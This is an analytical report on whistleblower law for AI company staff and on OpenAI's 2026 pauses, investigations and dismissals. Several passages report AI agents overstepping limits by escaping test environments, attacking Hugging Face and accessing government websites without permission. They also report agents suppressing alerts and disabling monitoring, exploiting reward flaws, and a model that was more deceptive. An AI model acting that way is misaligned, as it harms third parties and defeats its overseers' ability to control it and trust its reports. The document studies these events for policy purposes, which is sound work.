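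Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which adds to the state's general protection for people who report dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, like SB 53, it requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report internally. It also requires outside audits. Few of the people who build models at the leading companies work in Illinois, so the law probably has little direct effect on them.

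### The European Union's rules

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, as California's section 1102.5 does, but this leaves a smaller gap in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A company that discovers such a risk and ignores it may therefore be breaking the law. Kodama and Chen put the threshold for these duties at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53.

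The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press, which American law generally does not. A worker may go public if an authority has received a report but failed to take appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. In principle, this lets an insider threaten a company's reputation when an authority fails to act properly.

National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and usually give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch argue that such deadlines encourage people to report, because many would otherwise expect nothing to happen. Three months is still longer than the ten weeks of training left in the earlier example.

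Workers can also report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. For the first nine months, people who used the tool could not rely on Article 87 if their employer retaliated.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office has much stronger powers than California's Attorney General under SB 53. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the company reduce it. It can also request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with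 revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

A report could also delay a launch without a formal order. Most leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. If an insider revealed that a company planned to allow only five, the AI Office could press the company to allow the other 15, delaying the launch by three weeks.

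These powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The AI Office would therefore struggle to stop a training run in California, and a company might respond to a restriction by launching everywhere except Europe. The company would lose a lot of revenue, but its best model could keep getting more capable.

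The protection is also weakest for the people who know most. Kodama and Chen write that the Directive gives enforceable rights to employees with contracts under EU law, but most of the leading developers' researchers work in the United States. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports, so a covered employee in San Francisco who contacted the AI Office might have no statutory protection.

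The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have committed not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The commitment applies wherever the person works. But it is a promise to the regulator, and a fired employee in California probably could not enforce it in court. Meta declined to sign the Code and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

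Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the European Union. Britain's 1998 whistleblower law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if no AI-specific law has been broken.

The EU kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, did not change that date or Article 87. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but this makes little difference to the newest models. As of early December 2026, no insider's report appears to have led the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model.

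### What the companies' own policies provide

Most whistleblower reports start inside the company, where a manager could pause a project the same day. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous channel that is independent of executives and the legal team, preferably run by the board. The published policies fall short of this to different degrees.

**OpenAI.** Staff can raise concerns with managers or through an anonymous hotline, and the company handles the investigation. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, kept this authority after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, as part of commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This is the clearest case of people outside management who can stop a company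 from going ahead, but their stated power covers only releases, so a training run or a model used only by staff could continue.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an executive. Staff could report the officer's own conduct to the board, which also received regular summaries of serious breaches. Anthropic promised in the policy not to use nondisparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. It could eventually replace a board that ignored warnings, but replacing the board would take far longer than pausing a launch.

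**Google DeepMind** staff use Google's general system, in which they can raise concerns with managers, human resources or a helpline that accepts anonymous reports. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves decisions about releasing dangerous models to the company's internal governance bodies. No published document gives an outside body the right to overrule those decisions.

**Meta.** The company relies on a general code of conduct, and its own staff investigate complaints. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model with a critical risk that the company could not reduce, but Meta itself decides whether a model meets that description. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors could not easily halt a project against his wishes.

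xAI's August 2025 risk framework mentions whistleblower protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it gives no details about who would investigate an internal report. Bullock calls the framework barebones and says California has no realistic way to demand more.

SB 53's quarterly briefings for directors should make it harder for managers to suppress a report. At OpenAI, the briefings bring staff reports to people who can delay a release. At the other companies, the directors' independence from the chief executive in practice matters more than the reporting procedure.

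Outside reviewers have mostly assessed whether companies publish these policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic received the highest overall safety grade, a C+. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is also campaigning for companies to publish their policies. Publication lets staff check what the company has promised before they need it, but a grade based on documents is weak evidence of how managers respond when a report threatens a launch.

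### Surveys of AI company staff

Whether employees use these channels depends on whether they know about and trust them, and there are no reliable figures on how many do either. No respondent to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey had much confidence in the government's response, but the respondents were volunteers, so the survey does not show how common that view is among staff in general.

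Even a small random sample would be much more informative. If 29 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, it would be unlikely that more than 10% of the workforce disagreed, because otherwise the chance of 29 such answers in a row would be at most 0.9^29, or about 5%. This calculation doesn't hold when people choose whether to take part.

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its reporting channel. If 20% of those 100 answer a survey on whistleblowing but only 1% of the other 900 do, 20 of the 29 respondents will be distrustful. That is 69% of respondents, compared with 10% of all employees. A survey could also understate distrust, since the most frightened employees may not answer questions about their employer.

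The notices SB 53 requires should at least improve covered employees' knowledge of the rules. Trust is harder to create by law, and even an accurate measure of it would not show how many employees had seen a serious danger and kept quiet. The companies could find out how many have more cheaply than anyone else if they added a few anonymous questions to their existing staff surveys, and they could publish the answers.

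## Ignored warnings, pauses and investigations at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI employees warned executives about poorly monitored tests. The company's AI agents later attacked another firm, and OpenAI then paused some of its training twice and shelved a model. OpenAI has published a lot about these events, so outsiders can check at several points whether an insider's report caused a delay.

### The emails to executives

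Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They worried about how OpenAI measured the models' abilities and about the models' security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees told the Times, whose reporters saw the emails, that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

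The warning therefore caused no delay, even though the employees reported the problem to people who could have stopped the tests that day. There is no sign that fear of retaliation kept them from speaking up inside the company. Stronger whistleblower protection would not by itself have changed the executives' answer.

Protection could have made it safer for the two employees to report above the executives. A report through SB 53's anonymous process has to reach the directors, while an email to an executive does not. It is unclear whether the employees also tried that process. They could also have gone to California's Attorney General, who could not have halted a test but could have started asking questions before the attack. SB 53 did not protect them when they eventually spoke to a newspaper, and the story appeared ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

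OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns. Having such channels doesn't rebut the employees' complaint that executives had heard their concerns and gone ahead anyway.

### Years of complaints about security

Other staff had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, five people told Reuters for an investigation carried by AsiaOne (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

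Their main worry was that foreign governments and other outsiders could easily obtain OpenAI's secrets. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, for example, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the repository did not contain its models' weights. It had also restricted access to some research documents.

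Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in his security memo. These warnings were mostly about theft by people, so they did not predict what the agents did in July. Still, better security would have involved a similar tradeoff in both cases. AsiaOne notes that extra layers of protection can slow AI research, and quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, as saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

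In August 2026, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move came within weeks of the attack and was a much larger response than staff complaints appear to have produced in more than three years. The former employees may remember the warnings that failed better than the ones that worked, and OpenAI says it has always invested heavily in security. But even if the complaints achieved more than the former employees suggest, the attack is the more likely reason for such a large reassignment.

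### Missed signals before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's own systems and staff also detected signs of trouble before the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the 26 August technical report in which the company described them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet from a test environment that was supposed to prevent it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

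In July, the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, copied private code, and broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

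The report that finally made OpenAI act came from the victim, and no whistleblower law was needed to protect it. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The on-call staff's decision in June is especially relevant to the pace of AI development, because they had the practical power to stop work and saw no need to use it. They may have had good reasons given what they knew, because an agent that breaks a rule during a hacking test might look as if it is doing what the test requires.

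OpenAI's later statements also support the two employees' complaint. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools. In late October, it said that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI built those monitors after the attack and knew what to look for, so a system installed in the spring might have done worse. Even so, 30 hours would have been plenty of time to shut the tests down.

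Acting on the employees' warning might have saved OpenAI time. If the company had stopped the evaluation for a week in late June to improve monitoring, and this had prevented both the attack and the two-week training pause that followed in August, it would have lost one week instead of two. This scenario is optimistic, because OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August, but it shows why the number of pauses is a poor measure of how much early reports would delay AI development.

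Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. The EU's AI Office might therefore have been able to do little if an insider had brought it the warning.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited version of this work fairly quickly, then reviewed each project separately. On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for approval under the new security rules.

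OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The technical report had found that some agents earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, which could teach them to do it again. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

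OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the cyberattack skills of its upcoming model, Astra. The company also said that rapid progress in its internal research had made work on safeguards more urgent. It did not mention any warning from employees.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent, because the new monitoring uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power for both the monitored work and the monitoring, it could do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as before. But the company could buy more chips to make up the difference, and the monitoring covers only part of its computing.

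OpenAI's monitoring system now notifies the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff would therefore need a reason to continue an evaluation like the one in June, which went on because they saw no need to stop it. This could do more to turn warnings into delays than any change in how many warnings staff give, although the rule applies only to alerts from software and not to concerns that employees email to executives.

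The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic did not think it needed to slow down. A pause at OpenAI alone, especially one of only two weeks, might therefore have had little effect on how fast the world's best AI improved.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not prevent a launch, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September.

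OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had also just disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

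During the pause, OpenAI moved frontier training into environments with no internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI described the work in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 28 September, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

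A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for an improved Astra, and possibly only a few weeks. If OpenAI had always meant to release GPT-6.2 in November, customers missed one version and the company's progress in capability may not have slowed. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, states that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

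| What OpenAI slowed | How long | Stated cause | Stated role of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; some still paused on 18 August | Hugging Face incident | None |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, ending by mid-August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyberattack skills | None |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | Need for more evidence that safeguards work and models behave | None |
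| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | None |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | The model fell short in alignment tests | Researchers raised concerns |

The two pauses with a known length add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. They covered different work, so they did not necessarily delay any single model by that much. The hold on the largest run may have mattered more, but OpenAI has not said how long it lasted.

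In contrast, no insider's report is known to have prompted the US government's June 2026 export-control order, which made Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models for 19 days.

### Evidence that staff pressure contributed

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI delaying a model because of concerns its staff raised. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the company held back the model because of "security concerns voiced by its researchers".

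These researchers were probably doing their jobs. OpenAI tests its models before release and expects its safety teams to report the problems they find. SB 53 might have protected them, but there is no evidence that they would have kept quiet without it.

Still, executives accepted the safety concern that staff raised in September, after rejecting the one in the two employees' emails. Both concerns threatened a release date. Between the two, OpenAI had a very public accident and several state officials began to investigate. The September concern also came with test results about a particular model, which are harder to dismiss than a complaint that monitoring is inadequate. Both differences probably mattered.

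There is weaker evidence that pressure from staff affected the company's thinking more broadly. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Altman discussed asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping their tests. OpenAI's second pause began nine days after that report.

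The timing is weak evidence, because the research model's escape is enough to explain the second pause and OpenAI gave it as the reason. A manager who had just listened to worried staff might have agreed to a longer pause than before, but outsiders cannot tell. OpenAI was also short of computing power. By 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra. A training pause costs a company less money when it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

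The Times published its story about the ignored emails on 29 September, after OpenAI had begun its second pause and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the story's publication did not cause either decision. OpenAI may have known that the story was coming, though, since reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish.

### California's investigation

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident around the start of September. He was already connected to OpenAI's safety practices through commitments the company made during its 2025 restructuring. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

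The subpoena Bonta served at the end of September was part of this investigation. His office was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026).

In his complaint, Bonta objects at length to how OpenAI responded to his investigation. He alleges that the company "thwarted" it and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri, speaking for OpenAI, said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

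If Bonta's account is right, insiders could be very useful to him. A company that receives a subpoena (a legal demand for information) initially decides what to hand over and what to black out, and a dispute over that can take months. An employee who had seen the incident records could tell investigators what to ask for.

The lawsuit may also have made it safer for OpenAI staff to help the Attorney General. Staff who are not covered employees can safely report only violations of law. Before November, an engineer might have struggled to name a law that a badly monitored test broke, but the Attorney General has now named two. An engineer who gives his office evidence about similar tests has a much better argument for protection under section 1102.5, whatever the court decides.

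### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It appears to be the first suit by a US state over the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The complaint's title page cites two California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it promised that it tested its models under strict control. The public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers the public at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer by testing models in a flawed environment when it knew the models were dangerous.

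SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. But the older laws let him ask a judge to make a company change how it tests models, which SB 53 does not.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*; Bot Mutiny). The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a hypothetical one million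 misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The order to change practices could affect the pace of AI development more. News reports do not mention a request to halt training, but a judge might, for example, require OpenAI to prove that a test environment is secure before using it, and the next large run would have to wait for that proof. OpenAI has already adopted some safeguards of this kind, so the order might mainly stop it from dropping them later. No court appears to have ruled on any of this by early December.

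Under the same legal theory, if a dangerous test can be a public nuisance, an Attorney General who learned about one from an employee could ask a judge to stop it before an accident. That would be difficult in practice. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and he had a victim, a technical report and the company's own admissions. If an employee warned him about a test due to finish in a few weeks, he would have less evidence and far less time.

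### How the complaint uses employees' statements

In the opening pages of his complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress would very soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control." He uses the quotation to argue that the matter is urgent, but it is a general opinion about AI and contains no information about what happened in OpenAI's tests.

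Most of the specific facts in those pages have other sources. Bonta cites OpenAI's account of the attack, discoveries by the company and outsiders since July, and the admission about 80 losses of control. He also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, which fits the company's own technical report. According to Boone, Bonta also relied on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

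Employees' statements therefore help Bonta argue that the danger is serious, while OpenAI's disclosures supply much of the evidence that it happened. Insiders' role would be modest even if a protected report had led to the case. There is no public sign of such a report, though Bonta's office could have received one confidentially without saying so.

OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is partly fair, since Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed after July that their models had hacked real systems during testing. But similar failures at other labs would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own tests.

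### Other inquiries

In August, before California's formal investigation became public, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Both steps followed OpenAI's public announcement of the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, usually keeps its investigations confidential, and no public information appears to connect its inquiry into OpenAI with an insider's report.

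Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the incident during the summer. OpenAI replied on 31 August without mentioning that two employees had warned executives about monitoring. Casar learned of the warnings from the Times. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a second letter, in which they raised the omission and requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. No reply to the second letter appears to be public.

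In this case, an insider's disclosure did lead to questions from Congress a month later. The disclosure went through a newspaper, so whistleblower law played no part. The letter could not delay anything by itself, because Casar's party did not control the House and its members could not compel OpenAI to answer.

The 20 members of Congress also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They described the pause as still in force, as Constantin reported, but OpenAI says it had ended on 1 October, four weeks before the letter. The company announced this six days before the letter. Until then, the lawmakers would have needed someone inside OpenAI to tell them. Casar's staff may have drafted the request before the announcement, or they may have had in mind other work that was still on hold.

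No inquiry into OpenAI's 2026 incidents is known to have begun with a report protected by a whistleblower law. The state investigations followed a public accident, and Casar's second letter followed leaks to the press.

### Separating the accident from the staff

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's slowdowns is that accidents caused them. Each training pause came soon after agents escaped a test environment, and OpenAI gave the escape as a reason. Staff warnings before July led to no known pause. On this view, whistleblower protection would have made little difference to OpenAI's pace of development in 2026.

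Another explanation is that the accident made executives more willing to listen, so staff concerns caused delays that they would not have caused in the spring. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation better than the training pauses do. If it is right, whistleblower protection could be more useful after an accident than before one, because each extra report would be more likely to lead to action. The events at OpenAI cannot show which explanation is right, because the accident, the investigations, the resignations and the discovery of Astra's hacking skills all happened within about two months.

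The public record also over-represents warnings that executives ignored. Suppose that OpenAI staff sent 20 serious warnings in the first half of 2026 and executives acted on 18 of them. Reporters looking into the attack would have found the two that executives ignored, while the other 18 might have left no public trace except slightly later launches. But executives may also have ignored dozens of warnings that nobody has leaked.

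Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's but apparently less serious, and said in August that it did not need to slow down, so an escape during testing does not automatically lead to a pause. However, Anthropic has also delayed some early training for security work. SB 53 protected staff at both companies at the time, so it is impossible to tell from these cases what the law changed.

The best evidence may come from California's lawsuit. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, Bonta could demand the messages in which OpenAI executives decided to pause training and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Those messages would show whether anyone mentioned the two employees' emails, and whether executives were worried about what staff might tell a regulator next.

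## Dismissals, resignations and petitions by AI company staff in 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, the day it resumed training after its second pause. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. The three probably weren't whistleblowers in the legal sense, and neither were most of the other AI workers who spoke out that year.

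### The dismissals of 1 October

The dispute began on 1 September, when the technology news site The Information published leaked details of a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but left less of its reasoning visible to people. AI companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If more of a model's reasoning is hidden, staff can less easily notice if it is deceiving them.

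Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI tried to find the source of the article. In September, its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside AI safety researcher. It found that some of them had been messaging this person, reportedly using disappearing messages.

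A search like this could also expose a protected report. SB 53 lets a covered employee report to the Attorney General without telling the company, but an employee who had used the same phone to do so would have had to either reveal the report or refuse the search and look guilty.

Each researcher describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his account that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, though he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI gave him that reason verbally and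 did not identify any particular message.

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

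By Wang's account, her case did not involve outside groups. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

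OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It also told reporters that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). The company says it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

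Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, but employers rarely explain dismissals in public, and describing a leaked design might reveal more of it. Neither reason would have stopped OpenAI from giving the researchers the details privately, which they say it did not do.

The two accounts may also overlap. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but told it more than the company meant to allow. The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, so the limits may have been unclear to everyone.

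### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source for The Information, and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They asked OpenAI to:

1. keep its public promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company;
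2. preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models;
3. reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

The request about monitoring bears most directly on the pace of development. The researchers wrote that companies should not make their models harder to monitor as long as they rely on monitoring for safety. If hiding some of a model's reasoning improves its performance, a company that gave up the technique would have weaker models until it found another way to improve them. It would also fall behind any rival that kept using the technique, which is why Balesni was seeking a commitment from several companies at once.

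OpenAI said it agreed with all three recommendations. In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed and did not fire people for raising concerns. But agreeing in principle does not require OpenAI to abandon any particular design. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's paper on Astra described it as harder to monitor.

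### Whether the law should protect disclosures to outside groups

Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubted that the three researchers OpenAI fired had any whistleblower protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post he wrote before the researchers gave their side. He said California protects employees who take information to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

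Bullock gave no reasons in that post, but one may be LawAI's earlier concern about trade secrets. Anyone can set up a group and call it an AI safety organisation. Such a group may owe the company no duty of confidentiality, and its staff may later work for a competitor. A law that protected disclosures to all such groups could protect an engineer who handed a new training method to a friend's start-up.

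The main argument for protection is that outside researchers are often best able to understand a warning. Korbak and his co-authors write that safety staff see risks first and depend on outside experts to work out what to do about them. An employee who is unsure whether a test result is alarming could learn a lot from an hour with an independent specialist. Without that advice, they might stay silent about a serious danger or send a weak report to the Attorney General.

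Lawmakers could get much of this benefit from a narrower rule that protects disclosures to evaluators who are on a government-approved list and have accepted a legal duty of confidentiality. An employee in Korbak's position could then safely give METR evidence of a serious danger if METR were on the list, but a private chat with another researcher would stay unprotected. The rule wouldn't let anyone halt a project, but it would bring more evidence to people who can publish their conclusions, so launching a dangerous model would do more damage to a company's reputation.

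SB 53 might help Balesni because it protects warnings given inside the company, and he says he discussed his work with directors and executives. If he was a covered employee and had warned them of a catastrophic risk, he could sue and try to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. None of the three appears to have brought such a case.

### The executive who opposed adult mode

In January 2026, OpenAI faced a dispute over its firing of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for sexual conversations. She doubted that OpenAI could keep the feature away from teenagers or reliably block material that exploits children.

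OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false.

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it. In late March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Other staff and some investors had doubts about the feature by then, so it is unclear how much her objections contributed. The delay is also weak evidence about the pace of AI development, because adult mode mainly changed what ChatGPT would talk about and did not depend on a more capable model.

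Her objections fall well outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 might have covered them if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break a law, but nothing public shows she made that argument.

### The July petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main fear was that AI would speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control the results.

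The petition had 1,134 signatures by that evening, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI signatures had reached 394 by October, according to Korbak and colleagues.

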